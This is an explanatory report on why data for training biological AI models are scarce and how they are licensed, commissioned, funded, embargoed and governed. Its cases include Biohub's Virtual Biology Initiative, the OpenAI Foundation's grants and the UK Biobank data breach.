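# Scarce, licensed and commissioned data for training AI on biology, and how it could be governed

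## What data do biology models learn from, and why is there too little of it?

AI models of biology learn from measurements of living things to predict what nobody has measured yet, such as the shape of a protein, the effect of a mutation or the response of a cell to a drug. They need measurements because biologists do not know most of the rules that govern these things. A chess program, by contrast, can improve by playing against itself because its programmers know every rule of the game. The National Academies' *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2025), a chapter in a report to US agencies, draws this contrast with chess and Go and forecasts that AI in biology will continue to depend on large datasets.

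A biological AI model trains mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. The best known is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. A general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, trains mainly on text and code, and most of its ability in biology probably comes from papers and textbooks rather than raw measurements. The distinction between the two types is becoming less clear. Google's *CellGemma* reports that Google DeepMind engineers took a small general-purpose model, added a separate vocabulary item for each of nearly 20,000 human genes, and trained it on more than 564 million cell states to predict how cells react to treatments.

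Biological AI models are also much smaller than the leading general-purpose ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, surveyed 1,196 models relevant to biology in an undated report recent enough to cover Claude Opus 4.6. The largest biology-specific training runs used roughly a hundredth of the computing power of frontier general-purpose runs. Epoch AI's analysts point to the availability and quality of data as constraints on the field, and doubt that computing power is the main one.

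### The main kinds of data

Sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, illustrates each kind of data. Sequence data record the order of the letters in DNA, or of the amino acids that make up a protein. In people with the disease, they show a one-letter change in the gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Structure data give the positions of a molecule's atoms in three dimensions, and for sickle haemoglobin they show the altered patch where one molecule sticks to the next. Functional data link a sequence, or a change to it, to what it does. An example is a measurement of how readily sickle haemoglobin clumps into fibres when oxygen is low.

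Perturbation data record how cells respond when someone deliberately alters a gene, adds a drug or changes the cells' environment. A laboratory might switch off one gene in blood-forming cells and note which other genes become more or less active. Clinical data come from patients and include blood counts, scans, diagnoses and how often a person with sickle-cell disease has gone to hospital.

A single project often mixes several of these. For example, perturbation experiments usually measure their results by sequencing the RNA in each cell, which is the working copy the cell makes of its active genes, so researchers often count perturbation data in cells.

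### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is a public archive of molecular structures that researchers have worked out by experiment, for instance by passing X-rays through crystals or imaging frozen samples with electron microscopes. Scientists have filled it over five decades, and it holds more than 253,000 structures, according to *Virtual Cells Go Multiscale to Predict Complex Biology*, an article in the biotechnology trade magazine GEN. AlphaFold's training set was somewhat smaller, with experimentally derived structures for about 200,000 unique protein sequences, according to the summary of the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

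Each entry in such a training set pairs a protein's amino-acid sequence with its experimentally determined shape. The model predicts a shape from the sequence, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference between the predicted shape and the experimental one. After many passes through the archive, the model can predict shapes for proteins whose structures no laboratory has solved. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to work on protein structure prediction and computational protein design.

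The National Academies' committee credits the archive's common standards, curation and public access. Depositors describe their structures in the same way, curators check the entries, and anyone can download the whole collection. Protein structure also had an advantage that no archive can supply. Many proteins settle into one main shape, so two laboratories studying the same protein should find nearly the same structure. A cell's response to a drug has no single answer, because it varies with the type of cell, the dose, the time of measurement and the cell's recent history.

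Developers still use the PDB more than any other data source. Among the 1,009 models for which Epoch AI could identify training data, 159 used it. UniProt, a catalogue of protein sequences, came second with 93, and ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, came third with 69. Epoch AI connects this ranking with the large number of protein and small-molecule models in its survey. Researchers may well also be building protein models because protein data are available.

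"We do not yet have the equivalent of the PDB for cells," Tom Sercu told GEN. Sercu leads AI and engineering at Biohub, the research organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. Chan (2026) writes in *If AI Can Model Cells, Science Can Deliver Cures* that nobody has ever observed or measured the vast majority of cellular activity.

### Why so few fields have an equal of the PDB

The most obvious cause of the shortage is cost. Every functional measurement takes reagents, instruments and skilled labor, and living material takes time to grow and respond. Micha Breakstone, whose company Cellular Intelligence sells an alternative to trial and error, told GEN that working out how to grow a single new cell type can take a decade and tens of millions of dollars. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but the general point is not disputed. Money alone would not make it possible to measure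 everything, either. In *4 strategies for scaling biological data for AI-based discovery*, Ambrose Carr, Biohub's senior director of data, notes that a human body has trillions of cells, each with billions of interacting molecules, and concludes that exhaustive measurement is probably beyond current technology. He advises choosing a few biological problems and measuring those well.

Reading a sequence, by contrast, has become cheap, so sequences are plentiful while data on what they do is scarce. The Sequence Read Archive, a US public store of raw sequencing output, holds more than 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) by the National Academies' count. Sequencing identifies the letters but not their function. To learn whether a protein binds its target or falls apart when warm, someone has to make the protein and test it. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single changes, since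 each position could hold any of 19 alternatives, and about 16 million possible pairs of changes. No laboratory tests that many versions of one ordinary protein by hand, and a human cell makes thousands of different proteins.

The sequences lack labels, the contextual information a model needs to interpret a measurement. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies' chapter of the same title, gives virus databases as an example. They contain millions of sequences, but researchers have linked few of them to detailed measurements of how the virus behaves.

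Developers partly make up for missing labels by hiding some of the amino acids in a natural protein and training a model to guess them, much as a language model learns to guess words. ESM-2, which learned from millions of protein sequences, is the most popular model trained this way. Epoch AI's survey includes 253 models that developers adapted from an existing model, and 58 of them started from ESM-2. The method works because evolution has discarded most of the proteins that fail, so the surviving sequences give some information about what a protein can tolerate. But drug developers also want to know how tightly a molecule binds and whether a factory could make it. Natural sequences reveal little about either, as Fan Yang observes in Huxiu's *生物基础模型训练数据* (2026), a Chinese commentary on training data for biological models. Fan thinks 100 patient cases with a clear clinical outcome may teach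 a model far more than 10,000 cases with only a loosely related marker. The numbers are illustrative, and Fan reports no experiment to support them.

Merging data from several laboratories produces a larger dataset, but it also introduces batch effects, which are systematic differences in measurements caused by each laboratory's reagents, machines, staff and timing. If one hospital processed all the diseased samples and another all the healthy ones, a model could score well by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. Because batch effects are systematic, they do not cancel out as a dataset grows. Fan contrasts them with errors in text, which are mostly random and tend to cancel out. Test sets often share the batch effects of the training data, so a model that relies on them may still score well.

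Noise within a single laboratory also matters. Cellular Intelligence reports that a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, co-led by the company's scientific co-founder Allon Klein, compared more than 2,000 combinations of model design, task and noise level across gene activity, microscope images and protein sequences. Performance fell logarithmically as measurements became noisier. Many current methods capture fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, and the study found that this limits models of cells. The usual error rates of modern sequencing did little harm to models of protein sequences, which helps explain why protein models came first. The result favors Cellular Intelligence, which has its own measurement technology, but the range of data tested makes it more than a sales argument.

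Aevermann, Califano and colleagues (2025) write in *A path towards AI-scale, interoperable biological data* that biologists can generate huge volumes of data more easily every year but lack the standards and tools to combine the results. Metadata, the description of how and from what someone made a measurement, may be missing or use terms that another laboratory's software cannot match. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory that is building automated facilities to produce new biological data, gives the same explanation for slow progress. Its computational scientist Paramvir Dehal says that biology has fewer datasets to train on and that those it has are highly variable and differently organised. Large datasets are also expensive to move and reformat, so a university group may be unable to afford to use even a free one. Aevermann and colleagues put the charge for downloading data from a commercial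 cloud at about $50,000 or more per petabyte, and Carr estimates that moving or reformatting one large dataset might cost $100,000.

Some measurements never reach a database. Journals favor results that worked, and researchers build careers on them, so a laboratory that tests 200 variants and finds three good ones may describe only those three. The other 197 are also valuable for training a model, which has to learn where the boundary between success and failure lies. Unpublished failures are hard to count. Fan lists survivorship bias and the preferences of research funders among the causes of narrow datasets.

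Privacy rules restrict another part of the data. Researchers must give a legitimate scientific reason before a committee grants them access to dbGaP, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) database of human genetic studies. All of Us, a large NIH research programme, lets approved researchers analyse volunteers' health and genetic records inside its own computing environment, but they may not take out individual records or any machine-learning models they build there. These rules protect volunteers, but they also prevent outside developers from training on the records.

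Companies hold another share of the data. US rules on depositing data apply to publicly funded research, and the National Academies' committee notes that private firms have no duty to place the data they generate and fund in national repositories. Pharmaceutical companies have decades of test results, including many failures that journals never published. Outsiders cannot estimate the total with any confidence, and Epoch AI says it has little insight even into the models these companies build in-house.

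A developer who needs more than the public archives contain can therefore license data or commission them. Licensed data are existing data that an owner lets a developer use under contract, as when a drug company allows an AI firm to train on its old screening results. Commissioned data are new data that someone pays to have produced, with AI training as a stated purpose. One example is the Billion Cells Project, which Biohub (2026) describes as an effort, begun in 2025, to relieve the shortage of data that limits biological AI models, with 17 projects at universities and institutes. Licensing cannot supply measurements that nobody has made, and most of what could be measured in cells has not been.

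### How much is missing

In Epoch AI's *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov examined more than 360 biological models and found that training compute and dataset sizes rose steeply from 2017 to 2021, then grew more slowly. A later Epoch AI survey included 1,196 models, but it used language models to help search for releases since September 2024 and picked up many minor ones, so the two counts are not comparable. A large number of small models is also compatible with slow growth among the largest ones. Scarce data may have caused the slowdown, but university budgets could also explain it, since universities build most of the publicly documented models. Epoch AI later favoured the data explanation, although it had compute estimates for only a small part of its sample.

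The National Academies' committee called biological data the leading indicator of new AI applications in the life sciences, because a developer must first amass a suitable dataset. It recommended that US agencies watch for such datasets and decide beforehand which capability to test for once a given dataset exists. AlphaFold fits this pattern, but the PDB grew for decades before anyone could exploit it, so the existence of a dataset can show what may become possible but is a poor guide to when.

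For cells, the most ambitious estimate of the data needed comes from Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science. In CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, a Reuters story of 7 October 2026 on the expansion of Biohub's Virtual Biology Initiative, he said that current datasets hold hundreds of millions of cells and that an accurate predictive model would need billions and eventually trillions. In April 2026, in Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology*, he had put most current datasets at about a billion. He may have been counting different things, but both figures are far below the trillions he said would eventually be needed. Xaira Therapeutics, a drug company, has built what it calls the largest dataset of its kind, recording what happens when researchers turn down genes one by one across the genome. According to GEN, it has 25.6 million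 cells; a trillion is about 39,000 times as many.

There are about 200 million ways to turn off two of 20,000 genes at once. Testing each pair in 50 cells would take 10 billion cells for one cell type, without adding drugs or a second time point. Existing plans are far smaller. Aevermann and colleagues propose 520 million cells: 250 million with deliberate genetic changes, 70 million exposed to drugs, 100 million from 10,000 human donors and 100 mice, and 100 million from 25 animal species.

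Still, "trillions" is a judgement. A scaling law describes how a model's performance changes as its data or size grows, but Rives told Axios that "we don't yet know" its slope for cells. Without the slope, nobody can calculate how many cells are enough. Biohub is also raising money for data collection, so its estimate deserves some care. A large model that learns general principles may need data on only a fraction of the possible combinations, as AlphaFold did with proteins.

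Others think that a count of cells is the wrong target. Emma Lundberg, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the company GenBio AI, worries in GEN's article about a streetlight effect: "We're scaling what we can and not necessarily what we should." Most large cell datasets record RNA, because sequencing machines handle it well, but largely omit where proteins are inside the cell and when a response happens. Plesa (2026) goes further in *AI for Bio Doesn’t Need More Data*. The standard method kills a cell to measure some 20,000 variables once, whereas a living cell keeps sensing and correcting itself. Existing instruments can be fast, keep the cell alive or measure many things, but Plesa argues that none does all three. If so, more of these one-time measurements would not show how a cell changes over time.

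This objection is strong against plans that simply multiply today's measurements. It is weaker against the claim that data are scarce, because Plesa is also describing data that do not exist. Biohub concedes part of the argument through its own spending. Of its founding $500 million, $400 million is going to its internal work, much of it on new ways to image and measure cells.

### Open data and dual use

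Biologists were sharing data freely before AI developers wanted it. In Biohub's announcement, Eric Lander, founding director of the Broad Institute, describes a "long tradition" of assembling and freely sharing large-scale data, invoking the example of the Human Genome Project, the international effort that first sequenced the human genome. Part of the reason is practical, since a sequence is more informative when compared with those from other groups, and scientists can check each other's claims only if they can see the measurements.

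Funders turned the habit of sharing data into a condition of funding. In 2003 NIH began to require a data-sharing or management plan from any researcher who sought more than $500,000 in direct costs. In 2007 it removed the threshold for genome-wide association studies, which compare the genomes of many people to find variants that accompany a disease, and in 2014 it extended its policy as whole-genome sequencing became affordable. The National Academies' committee links these policies to a wish to speed up research and to worry about published results that nobody could reproduce. The habit has carried over into AI, where developers of 46% of the models in Epoch AI's survey share their training data.

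Biological data can also be dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes, which complicates open sharing. Research on how infectious agents cause disease helps scientists design vaccines and detect outbreaks, but some of the same knowledge could help someone cause harm. A model trained on such research can also be useful for both purposes. The National Academies' committee acknowledged the risk and still recommended more public, well-curated data, partly because it doubted that developers could identify the risky data points in advance. It also observed that NIH's genomic sharing policies of 2007 and 2014 dealt mainly with sample donors' privacy, and not with biosafety questions that sharing bacterial or viral data might raise.

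## Who is paying for new biological data, and why?

After one developer has trained a model on a biological dataset, others can use copies of it at almost no extra cost, whereas a reagent or an hour of a technician's time is used up. This makes the data worth sharing but hard to fund, because each company that could use a dataset gains most if another company pays for it and publishes it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of measurements would cost $100 million to make and would save each of five drug companies $40 million. The companies would save $200 million in total, but any one that paid alone would lose $60 million. If all five split the bill, each would pay $20 million and come out $20 million ahead. But if the data became public, a company that dropped out while the other four paid would save $40 million and pay nothing. If all five reason this way, nobody makes the measurements.

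A company has a reason to pay for data it can keep secret. If exclusive access is worth $130 million to it, it will spend the $100 million alone. Its rivals then go without, or spend the same amount again on nearly the same experiments. An embargo is a compromise between secrecy and immediate release. Only the dataset's funders may use it for a set period, and then it becomes public. A company will contribute if waiting would cost it more than its share of the bill. In the example, it joins if the delay would reduce its $40 million gain by more than $20 million. A longer embargo attracts more funders but makes everyone else wait longer.

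Developers, governments and foundations pay for biological data in five ways. A developer can license existing data, commission new data for private use, or run experiments in its own laboratory. Several funders can share the cost in return for an embargo, which delays the data's release to others. A government or charity can pay for data that anyone may use.

### Licensing and private commissioning

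Licensing should be the cheapest route, since the owner has already paid for the experiments. A drug company with decades of old test results gains from any fee, provided the buyer learns nothing that helps a competitor. But a buyer cannot judge the data without seeing them, and has less reason to pay after seeing them. The parties to a licence also seldom have to publish the price, so outsiders have trouble judging the size of this market.

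One attempt to obtain old drug-company data is public because a charity is paying for it. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is funding CTD Commons, a project to acquire and publish the files of failed or shelved drugs. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes the project and the Foundation's other grants. In each file, called a Common Technical Document (CTD), a company compiles the history of an experimental drug, including animal toxicology, manufacturing details and correspondence with the US Food and Drug Administration. Only a small fraction of that work appears in published papers.

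Mahajan and Trefethen write that the project will "test the possibility" of acquiring the files, so the acquisition is still only a plan. Price may be an obstacle. An owner can license the same data to one developer after another, but not once the data are published, so it might reasonably ask CTD Commons for more. But a company that has given up on a drug may have no other buyer for its files.

Private commissioning suits a company that wants new data before its rivals have them. Basecamp Research, a company based in London and Massachusetts that uses AI to design treatments, launched the Trillion Gene Atlas in March 2026 with Anthropic and two sequencing companies, Ultima Genomics and PacBio. NVIDIA is providing the computing infrastructure. According to pharmaphorum's *Basecamp lifts veil on Trillion Gene Atlas genomics push*, the partners intend to collect genetic data from more than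 100 million species at thousands of sites within two years. That is about 137,000 species a day, so most would have to be microbes, thousands of which can be sequenced from a single sample of soil or water.

The atlas will consist of sequences, already the cheapest and most plentiful kind of biological data. Basecamp argues that more are needed because public sequences cover a narrow range of life. It says 80% of current models built on gene sequences trained on a public database of fewer than 250 million sequences. Basecamp's own EDEN models had already trained on more than 10 billion new genes from over a million species. A hundred times that would be a trillion genes and 100 million species, so the company seems to have set its target by multiplying its existing collection.

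Basecamp says it aims to supply the training data for AI that designs medicines on demand. Its commercial motive is presumably that training on sequences its competitors lack may let it build models they cannot match. Anthropic's motive is less clear. pharmaphorum gives no sum for the project and does not report what Anthropic is contributing or will receive. Basecamp has collaborators in 31 countries, and what it owes them is a separate question from who pays for the sequencing.

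### What makes up Biohub's $1.8 billion

The largest shared effort is the Virtual Biology Initiative, which Biohub launched in April 2026 with $500 million of its own over five years. It is meant to measure how cells respond to changes, across many more cell types and conditions than scientists have studied, so that developers can train models to predict those responses. On 7 October 2026 Biohub announced new partners and a total of $1.8 billion. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) is the source for the breakdown below.

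| Contributor | Amount | New in October 2026? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million over five years | No, pledged in April | $400 million for its own technology and data, $100 million for outside research |
| US Department of Energy (DOE) | More than $500 million over five years | Yes | Laboratory measurement, modelling and computing |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million between them | Yes | New technologies and datasets |
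| NIH | More than $500 million | No, earlier federal spending | Existing datasets, repositories and knowledge bases |

About $1.3 billion remains for future work without the NIH line, and a little over $800 million of that was new in October, once Biohub's April pledge is also excluded. Exame's *Zuckerberg atrai Google e governo dos EUA para megaprojeto de IA* (2026) is one of the few press reports to state directly that the total is not all new money. NIH (2026) announces no new spending and describes its own part as bringing existing datasets together and helping Biohub to standardise them. Standardising the data is useful but will not add any measurements.

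Not all of the $1.3 billion will pay for measurements. DOE's share includes supercomputing, data systems and the use of large facilities such as the Joint Genome Institute, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence*. Many of those facilities already exist, and some of the money may cover running costs that DOE would have paid anyway. The three organisations signed a memorandum of understanding, which usually records intentions without binding anyone to spend, and DOE depends on Congress for its budget each year.

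Part of Biohub's $400 million goes to instruments that do not yet exist in the form it wants, such as microscopes that can image millions to billions of cells in living tissue. The $100 million for outside researchers comes to about $20 million a year. Biohub's Alex Rives told Axios in April that he hoped other funders would add to it. He said the advances in protein biology "came through decades of investment", and he wants to compress similar work on cells into five years.

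The partners' stated motives are scientific and medical. Max Jaderberg, president of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company whose parent, Alphabet, also owns Google DeepMind, adds the practical reason that no single organisation can currently produce all the data needed. This differs from the free-riding argument, because a company willing to pay for everything might still be unable to run enough experiments.

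Biohub also develops models, so it has its own interest in the data. EvolutionaryScale, an AI company that Rives co-founded, joined Biohub when he became its head of science. Biohub therefore both decides which measurements to make and trains models on the results. That may help, since model builders know what their models lack, but it also means that Biohub is not independent of the developers its data will serve.

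### What the embargo buys

Rives told CNA that the three companies can work on the data for a period before the public gets them, and that government-funded work running in parallel will carry no such restriction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push* that the period is one year, citing an interview in which Rives told Axios, "We have to have some incentive for commercial players." Exame, citing the same interview, reports that the exclusivity covers the data that the commercial partners develop.

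During that year the funders can train the first models on a dataset, choose their next experiments and apply for patents on molecules they find using the models. Patent offices generally favour whoever files first, so a year may be worth more to a drug company than to a university group writing a paper. Rives promised to release the data afterwards, but a company could keep the models it trained in the meantime. The funders may also influence which cells and conditions the laboratories measure first, though this is inferred from how such partnerships tend to work, not from any announced term.

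If the three companies paid equal shares, the head start and whatever else they receive cost each of them $100 million. This is not a reliable market price, because Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and co-founded Biohub, so Meta might have contributed without an embargo. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs both belong to Alphabet, which is therefore the only commercial funder independent of Biohub. Biohub plans to approach pharmaceutical companies next, and their response will be a better test of whether a year's head start is long enough.

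### Is the result open science?

In April Biohub promised to make the data it generates "open and freely available", and in October it said it expected the wider effort to produce an open resource. Its record gives some reason to believe this. In May 2026 it released two protein models free of charge, together with an atlas of 6.8 billion protein sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures (Biohub, 2026). It has also made measurements openly available before, including Tabula Sapiens, a collection of single-cell data from many human organs.

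The commercially funded data will be closed at first. Rives expects a first dataset in about a year, around October 2027. If companies paid for that dataset and their exclusive year starts when it is complete, everyone else will get it around October 2028, two years into a five-year plan. During the exclusive year, outsiders won't be able to check what the funders claim to have learned from it.

Biologists have accepted delays of this length before. The Protein Data Bank lets depositors hold back a new structure for up to a year, usually until their paper appears. The Human Genome Project was much stricter. In 1996 its leading laboratories agreed to post newly assembled stretches of sequence within 24 hours, partly to prevent the kind of private lead that Biohub is offering in return for funding.

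The embargo applies to data funded by the companies, whose $300 million is about 23% of the $1.3 billion meant for future work. That share will rise if pharmaceutical companies join on similar terms. Neither CNA nor Exame reports when the embargo year begins, whether a funder can extend it, or what users may do with the data afterwards. Science and Technology Daily's *AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article on AI companies' move into data production, points out that datasets within the initiative may have different release dates and conditions. On present evidence, Biohub is promising open data from its own and the government's work, and delayed open data from the companies' work. The best argument for the arrangement is that some of the delayed data might never exist without the companies' money.

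### Public and charitable money

A government or charity does not have to earn its money back from a dataset's users, so it can pay for the data and publish them immediately. The Genesis Mission, a US programme led by DOE, aims to double research productivity within a decade using AI. It includes DOE's contribution to the Biohub effort and the OPAL project, in which Berkeley Lab and three other national laboratories plan to use automated equipment to produce "the largest and most precise biological datasets ever assembled". The Berkeley team focuses on linking microbes' genes to their functions. The intended uses include fuels, chemicals and the recovery of critical minerals, for which a drug company would have little reason to pay.

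DOE has also selected 58 Genesis Mission projects through its biological and environmental research programme. DOE's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) lists only 13 of them under biotechnology, and many of the others deal with clouds, river flows or mineral deposits. DOE says that selection "is not a commitment" to provide funding, and that it may withdraw an offer during negotiations.

Data paid for with public money won't necessarily be public either. The sample contract for these awards, DOE's *Other Transaction Agreement for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), has two alternative appendices on data rights, one open and one proprietary. Rives said that government-funded data will carry no embargo, but that statement was about the work alongside Biohub's and may not apply to every Genesis Mission project.

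Among the charities, the OpenAI Foundation announced its Public Data for Health programme on 15 September 2026, with more than $125 million in grants to universities and non-profits. Mahajan and Trefethen, who wrote the announcement, justify the programme by arguing that some datasets of great public value may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. Besides CTD Commons, they describe two projects that will make new measurements.

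OpenADMET will test how small molecules enter the body and spread through it. Problems with these processes help explain why about 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. Every drug company faces them, so each would benefit from data that another had paid for. The project will also run competitions in which developers predict withheld results. The University of North Carolina will study hundreds of tumours of several types. Designers of personalised cancer vaccines currently infer from a tumour's genes which targets appear on the surface of its cells. The university will measure those targets directly, along with the strength of the patient's immune response to them, and publish the results without patients' identities.

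The Foundation says its motive is public benefit, and its choice of projects is consistent with that. OpenAI may also benefit commercially, because it can train on public data like anyone else and has far more computing power than most of the researchers who will download the data. That would not make the data less useful to a university.

Google's arrangement with the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre, is a similar mixture on a smaller scale. In June 2026 Google DeepMind and Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, committed $5 million a year to a consortium that will generate genomic datasets designed for training AI. Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Google DeepMind, Google.org and Sanger Institute to launch new AI consortium* describes the five-year term, which would bring the total to $25 million, as a shared intention subject to the terms of the agreement. The institute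 expects to share the results widely, and Google.org calls them open-access. In another partnership, by contrast, Google DeepMind is paying for a year's exclusivity.

A smaller group of charitable projects follows the same pattern, but their donors are not technology companies. The Fund for Science and Technology, for example, supports an accelerator in which the Allen Institute, the University of Washington and Fred Hutch Cancer Center will build open models and datasets for biological design, according to the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*.

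Jin Xin, deputy director of a life-science research institute in Shenzhen that belongs to the Chinese genomics group BGI, told Science and Technology Daily that as good data become public, competition may shift from owning data or algorithms towards the combined ability to produce data, build general models, check them in the laboratory and turn results into treatments. That could give a company a reason to help pay for data it cannot keep to itself. If it is already strong in several of these areas, it would lose little by paying for public data, and its weaker competitors would gain less from the data than open access might suggest.

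### Laboratories that produce their own data

A developer with its own laboratory bears the whole cost but avoids bargaining over who pays and who gets access. It can choose each measurement, keep the results of failed experiments, and decide whether to release anything.

CNA reports that Anthropic has added a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, to its work in biology. Science and Technology Daily, relying on foreign press reports, says the lab is in the San Francisco Bay Area and that Anthropic wants to work on diseases that established drug companies have largely neglected. It adds that the company has not begun clinical trials. Neither outlet gives a budget or reports that Anthropic will train its Claude models on the results. The lab may exist mainly to test ideas that Claude proposes. Such tests would still produce data, but it is too early to count the lab as a source of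 training data.

OpenAI has worked with an existing laboratory instead. Earlier in 2026, it and Ginkgo Bioworks, a US biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to automated laboratory equipment and tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds to find a cheaper way to make a standard test protein. The cost fell about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Those figures cover only the reaction's ingredients, not the equipment or the people who kept it running.

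The 36,000 results also form a dataset, each pairing a mixture with a measured outcome, including poor ones. One laboratory produced them all, which should limit batch effects. But they cover the production of only one protein, so the experiment is better evidence that an automated laboratory can produce labelled data quickly than that the data would improve a model at anything else. The newspaper does not report whether OpenAI trained a model on the results or who may use them now.

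Jin describes the larger ambition as a loop in which developers decide which measurements a model needs, a laboratory makes them, the developers retrain the model, and its new predictions determine the next experiments. Traditional AI drug discovery started with whatever data already existed. The loop lets developers target experiments at what the model is most uncertain about, so they might learn more from each dollar than they would by measuring everything in order. The saving depends on how much of the work machines can do, and at Ginkgo people still had to help.

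Equipment makers are also entering the field. On 7 October 2026, the day of Biohub's announcement, the life-science company Danaher said it would open an AI-driven laboratory in early 2027 to design, make and test antibodies. Science and Technology Daily reports that the system could be up to eight times as fast as conventional methods at finding molecules that bind to a chosen target, but nobody has yet confirmed this in practice.

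## Who may use the data, and what is owed to the people and countries it came from?

Nobody can own the fact that a particular protein unfolds at 60°C, so a company that pays for a million such measurements controls them mainly by keeping them secret and requiring recipients to sign a contract. The patients, communities and countries that supplied the samples may also have claims, which a contract between two companies cannot cancel.

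Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It suits drug companies' old test results, but the protection ends when the data become public, and it does not stop a rival from repeating the experiments. The EU and the UK also recognise a database right, which lasts 15 years and lets whoever invested in assembling a database stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. In 2004 the EU's highest court ruled that spending on finding, checking and presenting existing data counts towards this right, but spending on creating data does not. Lawyers can argue about whether a laboratory measurement creates data or finds data that already exist, so commissioned data may have weaker protection than a compilation of old results. The United States has no equivalent right, and its copyright law does not cover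 facts.

That leaves owners to rely on contracts, which bind only the parties that sign them. If the data leak, an owner can sue the licensee but may have little legal recourse against a stranger who finds the file online.

### Licence terms for AI training

Many licences for biological data predate large-scale AI training. If a licence permits "research", the parties may disagree over whether a company can use the data to train a model that it sells. Limits to a narrower purpose are also hard to enforce. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health records, scans and DNA data from about 500,000 British volunteers, allows only health-related research in the public interest. In a review of its own security, UK Biobank (2026) acknowledges that researchers have sometimes used the data for other purposes, including work that would not qualify as health research.

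A trained model can also let someone benefit from data they could not have obtained directly. UK Biobank no longer accepts applications from insurance companies, according to *UK Biobank*, a guide for researchers from Yale School of Public Health. But a university could train a model on the volunteers' records to predict heart disease, and an insurer might want that model as much as the records. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers supply a trained model to others on terms the researchers consider reasonable, if nobody can recover individual records from it. This guidance does not expressly exclude insurers, though other contract terms might. A data owner who wants to control what the data are used for therefore has to restrict the use of the model as well.

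Exclusive rights usually last for a limited time, like the year that Biohub's commercial funders get, or cover only one field. An owner might promise one developer sole use for cancer drugs and another sole use for industrial enzymes. That division works for a single molecule with a definite use, but less well for a general protein model, which can design for either market once it has been trained on the data.

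A clause against passing on the data should also cover indirect transfer. Suppose a drug company loads unpublished test results onto an AI provider's platform, and the provider uses them to improve a model that all its customers share. The company's competitors then benefit from the results without seeing them. *AI Meets The Lab* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day, advises companies to settle beforehand whether the provider may train its wider models on such data, and whether technical barriers as well as contract terms will keep clients' data apart. They should also agree on what happens to the data if either party changes ownership.

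When an AI company supplies a model and a drug company supplies the data that adapt it, ownership of the adapted model is awkward because neither can take its contribution back out. A contract can give the model to one and a right to use it to the other. Jones Day recommends that the parties also agree on a right to export the model, especially if one is a young biotech company. Without that right, the biotech company might own a model that it cannot move off its supplier's computers.

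### Why deleting the data leaves the model unchanged

Licences commonly require the user to delete the data when the agreement ends. But a trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in a separate file. Deleting the data does not change them, so the model makes the same predictions as before.

Removing one contribution from a trained neural network is difficult because each adjustment made during training depended on all the earlier ones. By contrast, a laboratory that has published the average blood pressure of 1,000 patients can remove one patient by subtracting that person's figure from the total and dividing by 999. The reliable remedy for a neural network is to train it again without the data, which means paying for the whole training run again. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that one of them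 has fully removed the data's influence.

A contract can instead require the developer to destroy the model. Regulators have used the same remedy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures.

### UK Biobank's rules and the 2026 breach

The volunteers UK Biobank recruited between 2006 and 2010 agreed that university and company researchers anywhere in the world could use their data on the same terms. UK Biobank decides on each project under an existing general ethics approval, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*. Asking half a million people about each of several thousand projects would be impractical. But this broad consent meant that people who joined in 2006 accepted uses nobody could have described to them, including generative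 AI. They can still withdraw and ask UK Biobank to delete their data and samples, but deletion is unlikely to affect models already trained on the data.

Under the AI guidance, a researcher who trains a model on individual records owns the model's design and weights. The researcher must return the weights to UK Biobank, which can make them available to others. The researcher may also share the trained model more widely, unless it could reproduce individual records, generate equivalent ones or otherwise substitute for access to the data. Nobody may put individual records into a publicly available generative model or post them on a searchable website such as GitHub.

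The researcher who judges whether a model is safe to share usually also wants to publish it. The security review by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee found "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a trained model to reproduce volunteers' records. If so, the weights that researchers return may themselves contain personal data. UK LLC (2026), another British health-data resource, currently avoids this problem by not letting any AI model leave its secure computing environment. This protects volunteers better but is of little use to a developer who wants a working product.

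The breach that led to the review did not depend on AI. In April 2026 UK Biobank learned that its volunteers' data had been listed for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese resale site owned by Alibaba. At least one of the three listings appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers (Murray, 2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*). Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. In two of the three cases, the lead researchers said someone outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's account to export records. UK Biobank had forbidden most such downloads since 2024, but it had no system for checking what left its platform.

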